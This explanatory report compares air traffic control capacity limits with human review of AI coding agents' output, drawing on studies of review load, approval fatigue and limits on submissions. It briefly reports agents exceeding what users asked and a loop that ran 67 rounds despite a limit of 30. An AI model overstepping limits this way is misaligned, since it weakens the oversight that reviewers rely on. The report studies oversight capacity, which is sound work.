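The scheme's first period ran from 2012 to 2014. EUbusiness lists its targets for 2014, which included an average delay of 0.5 minutes per flight and an average charge to airlines of €53.92 per unit of traffic. It had no EU-wide safety target. The current period, the fourth, runs from 2025 to 2029. The Performance Review Board's *SES Performance and Charging Scheme*, a page by the experts who advise the European Commission, gives the EU-wide targets:

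| Year | En route delay per flight (min) | Extra distance flown | Change in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.9 | 2.80% | −1.2% |
| 2026 | 0.7 | 2.75% | −1.2% |
| 2027 | 0.6 | 2.71% | −1.2% |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 2.68% | −1.2% |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 2.66% | −1.2% |

A provider's unit cost is its planned cost divided by its traffic, measured in service units that reflect distance flown and aircraft weight. For 2025 the Netherlands planned to spend €314 million on 3.07 million units, or about €102 each. Each country writes a plan with its own targets, and the European Commission can send the plan back if the targets are too weak.

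The safety targets set minimum standards for how well providers manage risk, for example in their safety culture, but don't limit how often aircraft may come too close to each other. *Target Ranges Report Annex I* (2023), by the same advisers under their earlier name, the Performance Review Body, says safety also serves as a check on the effects of the other targets.

### A bonus measured in seconds

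Providers can earn a bonus or pay a penalty depending on their delay. The delay bands published by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, are very narrow. The 2025 target is 0.05 minutes (3 seconds) per flight, and an average between 2.7 and 3.3 seconds has no financial effect. The bonus grows as the average falls from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds, and the penalty grows as it rises from 3.3 to 3.9.

If a provider with 250,000 flights a year had the same bands, only 7,500 minutes of delay a year would separate the full bonus from the full penalty. In the earlier example, one missing team on one afternoon caused about 7,090 minutes of delay.

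Whether a delay counts against a provider can therefore depend on its recorded cause. The Performance Review Commission lists twelve countries in the scheme, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, whose incentives leave out delay from weather, strikes and "other" causes. Britain, outside the scheme, does the same. If every country did this, more than 40 per cent of the 2024 delay would not count. A provider could then turn a penalty into a bonus by recording a staff shortage as weather. The Commission points out this possibility but doesn't show that anyone has done it deliberately.

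Under a stricter rule in a document from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, providers should not record delay as a capacity problem if sectors were merged or if the limit was below the sector's highest declared capacity. They should blame outside causes such as weather only if no internal problem kept them from offering full capacity. The rule closes one loophole but gives providers a reason to lower their declared maximum, because delay at that limit would again count as a capacity problem.

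EUROCONTROL's members have also agreed to add a delay code for cases where more controllers could have provided more capacity. As of March 2025, they had made no similar progress on weather delay.

### How the FAA differs

Congress funds the FAA mostly from taxes on air tickets, cargo and fuel, and partly from general taxation. The agency has no unit-cost target of the European kind and pays no penalty for delay, so a higher MAP earns it no money. Its incentives are more political, because airlines complain to the agency and to Congress, which decides how many controllers the agency can afford.

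Local staff may still have their own reasons to change the declared capacity. For example, a wish for fewer alerts might explain some of Miami's raised MAPs.

### Reasons to declare more

Delay targets and airline complaints push declared capacities up. Raising the declared figure is also much quicker than training a controller, and better equipment or simpler routes can justify the increase.

The Performance Review Commission found that several centres with fast-growing traffic had raised their declared capacities. These included Budapest, discussed earlier, as well as Zagreb and Belgrade, which made general increases. Delay increased several-fold at all three.

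This doesn't show that the new figures were too high, because the Performance Review Commission compared traffic, sector hours and delay, but not workload. The older comparison at Maastricht is better evidence. Four of its twelve sectors had a declared capacity above the simulated one, though that result depends on how well the simulation reflected controllers' work.

### Reasons to declare less

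If a controller is overloaded and two aircraft collide, a court may ask who set the limit and who drew up the roster. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while one controller was working two positions and a colleague rested. A Swiss court convicted four of the provider's employees in 2007, including managers. People who could face such a trial have a strong reason to declare less capacity than controllers can handle, and airlines pay for the resulting delays.

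Providers also declare less capacity while controllers are learning new equipment. The Paris centre tried out its 4-FLIGHT system with live traffic from 9 January to 14 February 2024. According to FABEC's *Capacity Report* (2024), a review by a group of central European states and their providers, the trial generally reduced sector capacities by 30 per cent, and a few by half. It caused 40,935 minutes of delay in February. Munich introduced a new system in 2023 and had still restored only part of its sector capacity in 2024.

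A provider may also declare less capacity when it is short of staff. Rome reduced its sector capacities in 2024 while traffic grew by 15 per cent, and its delay rose from almost nothing to 805,000 minutes. The Network Manager reported staffing as a significant constraint. It is hard to tell how much of the reduction reflected what a full team could handle and how much reflected a shortage of teams.

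Controllers can influence declared capacity too, since they take part in capacity studies and can object to a result they consider unsafe. They could use that influence to bargain in a dispute over staffing. However, in its summary of thirteen centres that caused or had recently caused heavy delay, the Performance Review Commission doesn't attribute any reduction in capacity to a labour dispute.

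*Capacity and Throughput*, a chapter comparing Brazilian and European airports, says that European airports' declared capacities also allow for noise rules, parking stands and political caps, which have little to do with controllers. The chapter estimates arrival capacity as half of the declared hourly total, and Amsterdam's busy-hour arrivals exceeded that estimate. A cap on yearly flights may have affected the declared figure, or half may be a poor estimate, because an airport can handle more arrivals in an hour with fewer departures.

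### Savings that came back as delay

Hiring fewer trainees or postponing projects helps a provider meet its cost target for a few years. According to the Performance Review Commission, providers took on far fewer trainees between 2010 and 2016, most likely to cut costs after traffic fell in 2009 and the EU scheme began. Investment between 2012 and 2017 was about 25 per cent below plan, although airlines were already paying for the projects through their charges.

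The Performance Review Commission's *PRR 2017*, written before the jump in 2018 was complete, warned that rising delay costs were absorbing a significant share of the savings from pressure on unit costs. By 2023 the average unit cost across Europe had fallen to €55.60, the lowest since the commission's records began. In 2023 prices, the cost of en route control rose from about €9.1 billion in 2019 to €9.2 billion in 2024, while the estimated cost of delay rose by about €650 million. The reviewers conclude that delay in 2024 cost airlines far more than they had saved from the pressure on unit costs.

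Unit cost is lower partly because traffic has grown. The Performance Review Commission says only that reduced recruitment and postponed projects are "likely to have contributed" to the capacity shortage.

The argument for paying more is still strong. In the earlier example, being short of a team of two controllers for three hours saved the provider six hours of work but cost airlines about €900,000. The provider would have to employ those controllers all year to have them on that afternoon, but avoiding the delays on a few such afternoons would save airlines many times what the controllers cost. However, the provider pays for the staff, while airlines get most of the benefit. The Performance Review Commission also says that providers face limited consequences for planning or supplying too little capacity, and recommends judging them on the cost of control and the cost of delay together.

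A current dispute over the Dutch plan shows how hard it is to balance cost and capacity under separate targets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/865* (2026) opened a detailed examination of the plan, under which unit cost would rise by 0.3 per cent a year instead of falling by 1.2 per cent. The extra cost is about €77 million over five years. EU rules allow it if it pays only for capacity or restructuring, and the Netherlands lists capacity projects worth €160 million.

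That would more than cover the €77 million, but the Commission also compares costs with a longer trend that includes the previous period, and on that measure the gap is €370 million. The largest project trains controllers at Amsterdam for €88 million. It raises the number of controllers working en route sectors only from 82 to 85, because most of the newcomers will replace people who retire. The Netherlands also says that staffing for the peaks at Amsterdam's airport costs an extra €40 million a year, a claim the Performance Review Board could not verify.

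The European Commission had earlier found Germany's cost targets too weak as well, although Germany's Karlsruhe centre produced more delay in 2024 than any other centre. ETF (2025), the European federation of transport unions, accuses the Commission of still putting cost ahead of the other targets. The providers' association largely agrees, though both groups have an interest in larger budgets. The rules do allow extra spending on capacity, but a country must prove that its spending qualifies.

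### Why extra sectors add less and less

The cost of capacity also depends on how busy the airspace already is. Wangnick studied this in *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs*, using minute-by-minute records of flights and open sectors since 2011 at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, where he works. Maastricht is a good place to look for limits because its teams handle up to twice as many aircraft at a time as teams at comparable centres.

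Supervisors there run each of three groups of airspace as one sector at night and split it into several during the day. Every open sector needs an average of 3.3 controllers on duty, so the staff cost rises in a straight line. Capacity rises more slowly, because each split leaves every team with fewer aircraft. These invented figures show the effect:

| Open sectors | Aircraft per sector | Aircraft in the group | Controllers on duty | Extra controllers per extra aircraft |
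|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 33 | 9.9 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 45 | 16.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 23.1 | 3.3 |

Eight sectors with 6 aircraft each would bring the total back down to 48. Similarly, in 2017 the centre briefly split its Brussels group into seven sectors and handled fewer aircraft on average than with six.

Wangnick describes the cost as growing exponentially, but he didn't fit an exponential curve to it. In the example the cost grows faster than exponentially, because beyond some point no amount of money buys more capacity. His data also count the aircraft that were in each sector, not the number the team could have handled, so some of the small sectors may have had spare capacity.

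He also concludes that in the densest airspace, delay at the busiest moments now comes mainly from the limit on how much each team can handle, rather than from a lack of staff. This is an inference, because the study didn't examine delay. IATA's *Europe Capacity Cliff* blames Maastricht's 2018 delays on a staff shortage, saying that the centre had not increased its number of controllers since 2013 and could not staff all its sectors. Both explanations could be right at different times of day. An extra team adds little capacity when a sector group is already split into six sectors, but a lot when a staff shortage keeps it at three.

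### Why busy sectors are half full

Maastricht's sectors held about 9 aircraft on average, although the limits that staff use to decide when to split them were nearly twice as high. Wangnick attributes the gap to random bunching. Flow managers can control how many flights enter per hour, but take-off times vary, aircraft climb at different speeds and controllers upstream change their paths. The number of aircraft in a sector then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce:

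probability of n aircraft = mᵃ × e⁻ᵐ / n!, with a = n

Here m is the average. If a team can safely handle 18 aircraft, the formula gives the time it would spend above that limit:

| Average aircraft | Share of time above 18 | Time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.24% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 3.7% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 18% | 11 minutes |
| 18 | 44% | 26 minutes |

Raising the average from 9 to 12 would let the centre handle the same traffic with a quarter fewer sector hours, but the share of time that teams spend over the limit would rise about fifteenfold. In one sector that Wangnick examined, the average number of aircraft in a minute exceeded the limit for sustained traffic 0.30 per cent of the time and the limit for short peaks 0.04 per cent of the time. These figures are consistent with his explanation.

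The loss can be less than half. With a limit of 24 aircraft and about the same risk of exceeding it, the average could be 13. Equipment that let a team handle a third more aircraft could therefore raise average traffic by more than 40 per cent.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap a little. The limits apply to every flight present at any point in a minute, which gives one or two more aircraft than the average over that minute, and they include a margin for forecasting errors. Some sectors are also half empty because traffic is light, especially at night.

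The bunching is not inevitable, although Wangnick calls the resulting loss of capacity unavoidable. In the earlier example of 45 evenly spaced flights, the team never had more than about nine aircraft at once. Tighter take-off windows or more metering would recover some of the lost capacity, if airports and neighbouring centres could keep to the times.

Fuller sectors lower a provider's unit cost, but the extra overloads appear only in records of sector occupancy, for which the EU scheme has no target. This is a danger when a provider is under pressure to cut costs. Wangnick suggests changing the scheme to require providers to monitor overloads.

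### Do the limits make flying safer?

Losses of separation are probably more common when controllers have too much to do, since they are then more likely to miss a conflict. In the FAA's simulation of 2006 and 2007, losses of separation became much more common as traffic got more complex, but there is little evidence from real traffic.

Accidents are too rare to show whether overloading a sector makes it less safe. The Performance Review Commission reports none between 2020 and 2023 in which air traffic management played a part, among aircraft over 2,250 kilograms. It has started to look at near misses instead. In July 2024 it found about 25 close encounters per 100,000 flight hours in Spanish airspace that might have preceded a loss of separation. From May to December 2024, onboard collision-avoidance systems across Europe issued instructions to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed about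 once every 12,500 flight hours. The Performance Review Commission breaks these instructions down by altitude, but not by how busy the sector was. Wangnick measured how often sectors were over their limits, but not what happened in those minutes.

Combining the two kinds of data could test the limits directly. If the number of aircraft follows the Poisson pattern with an average of 9, about 0.5 per cent of flight time falls in minutes with more than 18 aircraft. At the Spanish rate, a million flight hours would produce 250 close encounters. One or two of them would fall in those minutes if crowding made no difference, and about 13 if it made encounters ten times as likely. Detecting a smaller effect would take several million flight hours, but according to Wangnick the Network Manager already has both the flight paths and the times when sectors were open.

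Even a clear result would cover only one kind of overload. The controller at Überlingen needed a second controller at the other position. A limit on the number of aircraft would not have helped him, because he was handling just a few.

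## Are AI agents producing more work than people can review?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A person gives it a goal and may step in along the way.

People review agents' work by reading a code change before it goes into use, approving an action before the agent takes it, or checking a report the agent wrote. Most measurements concern code, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change and when. In some companies and projects, agents' output has clearly outgrown people's review capacity, the amount they can check properly in a set period. It is much less clear how many faults have got through as a result.

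### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The researchers attributed only part of that increase to AI. They compared developers' output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Most other companies should probably expect a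 smaller gain, since this one put no limit on spending on AI tools.

Review changed at the same time:

| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

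For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that human reviewers commented on in writing rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment.

Three a month may be close to what these reviewers could manage alongside their own work. But an approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change, and reviewers may have had less to add after an automated reviewer had commented.

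Queues grew too. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for size, author and month. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The threshold for all changes recovered sooner because more of them skipped careful review.

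### What flat revert rates can hide

Programmers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the study than at the start, and the merge rate barely changed. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change.

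Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert rate. Suppose programmers revert 2 per cent of changes, three months after merging them. If the number of changes doubles in those three months, reverts will make up only 1 per cent of pull requests in the month they happen, even though the code is no better. Much of the AI-written code was also less than six months old when the study ended.

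Bug fixes are a better guide. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be to old code or to new AI-written code, so the researchers checked whether developers were more likely to open a fix within a week of merging an AI-authored change. They were, by 5.3 percentage points, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem mostly to have been doing more work overall. The test misses faults that surface months later or that a colleague fixes.

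Other evidence points the opposite way. A Hyrax blog post (2026) reports Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent, median time in review by 441.5 per cent, and merges without any review by 31.3 per cent. Both companies are vendors with an interest in the problem, and the post gives too little detail to show how much of these increases AI caused.

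### More code than releases

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing software, and AI's effect shrinks along the way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

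| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If a stage depends equally on both, the formula is:

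output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's work and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21 per cent, and no increase in A can raise output by more than 26 per cent unless H rises too.

The study didn't time reviewers, so it can't show how much of the bottleneck is review. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 comes after developers open pull requests, but it also covers decisions about what to build and when to release it. A developer can greatly improve one project without starting another. Demand may also be a limit. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

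### How closely people read agents' changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. Much of this reflects which projects the agents worked in. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29 per cent of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35 per cent of the people's. By the study's counts, a person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the people's.

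About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of their comments on other people's pull requests.

Human review of agents' work may have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. However, 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

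Reviewers may also get used to approving. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during seven months of 2025. They compared each reviewer's earliest tenth of reviews with the latest:

- The approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent.
- Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.
- The length of those comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review.

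In a separate comparison of the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits this pattern best. But they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents were updated during those months. If the code was improving, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), had trouble finding signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, partly because the median comment was 11 words long.

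Studies also disagree on whether agents' changes take longer to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster and drew more comments than people's, but the differences were negligible.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, which can mean hundreds of prompts in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The study covers only reports of damage, so it doesn't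 show how often approval fails.

People who do see the prompts often don't read them. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is small, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. If so, software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust, and ask even less often.

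Another remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and to approve actions inside it automatically. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that this cut approval prompts in its coding agent by 84 per cent. With fewer prompts, users could give each one more attention. But someone has to set the sandbox's limits correctly, and an agent can stay within them and still do more than the user asked, as several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found.

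### Projects that limited submissions

Anyone can use an open-source project's code and propose changes to it, so the people who run the project can't choose how much work strangers send them. Volunteers often review these changes, and a contributor with an agent can now produce a plausible one without understanding the project.

The clearest case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project paid outsiders to report security flaws for six years, but ended the scheme in January 2026. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions had cut the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. The maintainers therefore had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw.

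Others have restricted submissions without stopping them entirely. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, requires contributors to disclose any use of AI and to understand the code they submit. The Linux kernel project keeps duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports off its private security list. Codeberg, a code-hosting site, has banned contributions generated by language models.

Afroz and colleagues also examined more than 2 million pull requests and issues (reports of bugs or requests for features) in 294 projects. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers merged was 18 per cent below the earlier trend. The estimate is based on 2025 being the year AI arrived, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed that year. Maintainers may also have become warier of all strangers, including those who didn't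 use AI.

So far, explicit complaints are concentrated in a few projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a term for low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, fewer than 1 per cent of those searched, and two of the 76 received 42 per cent of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. The search missed pull requests that maintainers closed without marking, so the true number is probably much higher.

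A study by Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these 118, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required a person to be involved and 51 per cent required disclosure. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners. They found that reviewers' willingness to spend time on an AI-authored change depended on whether it was limited in scope and tested, and whether someone would answer questions about it and maintain it afterwards.

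### What automated reviewers miss

Automated review could raise review capacity if it reliably caught what people catch. He and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the company's automated reviewers missed, although those reviewers had taken over some of the human work. Some of the best comparisons between automated and human review use scientific papers, for which human reviews are available.

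In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. Any two human reviewers made the same criticism only 3.4 per cent of the time, so the 46 per cent figure doesn't mean the AI reviewers missed half the faults. When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, it was correct 82 per cent of the time.

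AI reviewers agreed with each other far more often than human reviewers did, on 21 per cent of their points, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person would. Software review could have a similar problem if the same model writes and reviews a change, since it may miss the same faults both times.

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of those surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the reviews missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

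## Could AI agents be held to a declared review capacity?

A company that runs its own AI agents has one advantage over an air traffic provider: it decides when each agent starts work. It could estimate how much output its staff can check in an hour and start only as many tasks as they can review. Organisations already limit AI-assisted work in cruder ways, but none of these limits appears to be based on measuring how much reviewers can handle.

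### Declaring a figure

The closest proposal is in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's government. Under it, each organisation would set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and period. When the load exceeded that maximum, the system would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *The CASE Framework* (2026) also treats oversight as a channel with a measured capacity, which tools such as automated triage can multiply.

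To find its review capacity, a company would need to time reviews of each kind of task and decide how much of each hour reviewers may spend on them. Europe's 70 per cent threshold would do as a first guess, but EUROCONTROL calibrated it for controllers, and it may not suit someone reading code. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that anyone can send work to, suggests a more direct method. For each type of task, the institution plots reviewers' daily workload against their mistakes, such as missed defects and approvals later reversed, and sets the limit below the point where mistakes begin to rise.

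### From a figure to a schedule

The rest of the scheme could be modeled on flow management. Software would list the running tasks, estimate when each will finish and how long its review will take, and add up the minutes of review due in each hour.

If a reviewer's hour is already full, the next task waits to start. It starts early enough for the agent to finish by the reviewer's next free slot, so a two-hour task with a 15:00 slot starts at 13:00. If an agent fails and leaves its slot empty, the software moves later tasks up, as compression does in a ground delay program.

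Task start times also need to be staggered. Four half-hour tasks that start together at 9:00 all finish at 9:30 and leave the reviewer with 40 minutes of reading. If they start 15 minutes apart, the reviewer can finish each review before the next task is done.

An overloaded reviewer could pass work to a colleague, who would have to accept it and have time for it, as in a handoff between sectors. Passing on a review is harder, though, because the colleague may need to learn an unfamiliar part of the code first.

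A standing cap on the number of agents running at once would guard against errors in the forecast. Software has to enforce it, because agents don't reliably keep to limits that appear only in their instructions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a loop that ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30. The cap also has to count agents that other agents start. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of these sub-agents and stopping them when their parent is shut down.

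### One reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose a reviewer can spend 42 minutes of each hour reviewing, which is 70 per cent, and each task takes 10 minutes to review. The reviewer can clear 4.2 tasks an hour. By Little's law, the number of agents this supports is that rate times the running time, so about 2 agents on half-hour tasks (4.2 × 0.5) or 8 on two-hour tasks (4.2 × 2). Doubling the review time halves the number of agents:

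| Minutes per review | Tasks cleared an hour | Agents on half-hour tasks | Agents on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Longer tasks seem to let one person supervise many more agents, but only if the longer tasks don't produce more to read. If a two-hour task takes four times as long to review as a half-hour one, the reviewer can support two agents either way.

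The table also assumes that one review is enough. Nygard (2026), in *AI versus throughput*, points out that an agent's fix for a defect is a new change that someone has to check, and calls this extra load "failure demand". If reviewers send back 30 per cent of what they read, and each fix takes as long to review as the original, 4.2 reviews an hour yield only 2.9 finished tasks. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A capacity measured on people's work would therefore be a little too high for agents' work.

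### Limits already in use

Existing limits mostly restrict how much each outsider can submit. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced that projects could accept pull requests only from collaborators or switch them off altogether, which is the nearest equivalent of a ground stop. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a finer control, introduced on 17 June, that lets a project cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Someone at the cap has to close one or get it merged before opening another.

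GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, but drafts do not. Developers merge more than 90 million pull requests a month on GitHub, up from about 25 million in January 2023. In the article, a maintainer of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the feature keeps pull requests to a level his team can cope with. This is his judgement of the team's capacity rather than a measurement, and GitHub chose which maintainers to quote.

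Some projects set their own limits on open pull requests. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), the coding tool Kilo Code allows each contributor three. According to the same paper, projects most often respond to poor AI-written submissions by closing them, which still takes someone's time. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI rules of 67 open-source projects and list "capacity and queue control" among 12 strategies. One example is Jaeger, a software monitoring tool, which limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open.

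A per-person limit on open pull requests doesn't cap the total. If 100 strangers each have three pull requests open, the maintainers have 300 to read. GitHub also acknowledges that its limit doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects at once.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that journals may not have reviewed yet, has a similar limit. From 1 October 2026, each submitter can send at most two papers a month. Volunteers screen the submissions, and the site received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the rule a stopgap while the site improves its moderation tools.

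The Russian news site The Insider reports that rejected papers also count toward the limit, because moderators spend time on them. This limit therefore comes closest to counting the review work a submitter creates. But a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a group of five could send ten a month. The limit is also the same in every subject, although submissions grew more than sixfold in the AI section and doubled elsewhere. If it reflected moderators' capacity, it would probably differ between sections. The current limit may still suit the problem. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

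Other organisations have instead reduced the reward for submitting. curl stopped paying for security reports but continued to accept them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that Google paused payments for flaws in its open-source software because most of the automated submissions were invalid.

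Inside companies, the nearest tool is the work-in-progress limit, which caps the number of unfinished items at a stage of production. In an example from AWS's *Deliver Faster by Limiting Work in Progress*, a team allows only four items in testing, so earlier stages must slow down when testing is full. Yeret Agility's *WIP Limits in Scrum with Kanban*, a trainer's guide, recommends such limits for teams with AI coding tools, but it is advice rather than evidence. Many teams use a merge queue, which tests approved changes in turn before adding them to the shared code. It comes after review, so it doesn't limit the reviewer's workload.

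To calculate its review capacity, a team needs to know how fast work arrives and how fast reviewers clear it. Few teams may have this data. The blogger jawnb claims in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* that most teams know exactly how often they release software but not how long a pull request waits for review.

### Why holding an agent costs little

An aircraft held at the gate has passengers on board and a crew on duty, but an agent that hasn't started has neither and burns no fuel, so holding it only delays the result.

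Holding agents' tasks before they start is better than letting agents run freely and leaving their output in a queue. Finished work can wait, unlike an aircraft in the air, but finished code goes out of date as colleagues change the code around it, and a long queue puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. A small stock of finished work is still useful because it keeps the reviewer busy when an agent runs late, just as a few circling aircraft keep a runway busy.

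Without a limit, the reviewers' time still runs out, but nobody decides which work goes unread. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Naito argues that a cap makes the choice of which work to admit explicit, so people can discuss and audit it.

However, a cap on review hours doesn't shorten the queue. Naito shows that if work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can clear it, the backlog grows without limit. If work grows by 30 per cent a year, even doubling the number of reviewers only postpones the overload by 2.6 years. This matters most where strangers send the work, because a company can drop the least useful tasks from its own backlog before starting them.

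### Reviews vary more than handoffs

The most technical objection is that review time is hard to predict, whereas a controller's handoff takes seconds and follows a set procedure. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) explained only 20 per cent of the variation in the number of review comments from what was known when a change arrived. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes fall into two groups, those that merge at once and those that go through a long series of failed revisions, so the average effort describes neither.

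This variation lengthens the queue even when the average is right. If work arrives at random, the average wait is:

average wait = (time per review / 2) × (1 + V) × u / (1 − u)

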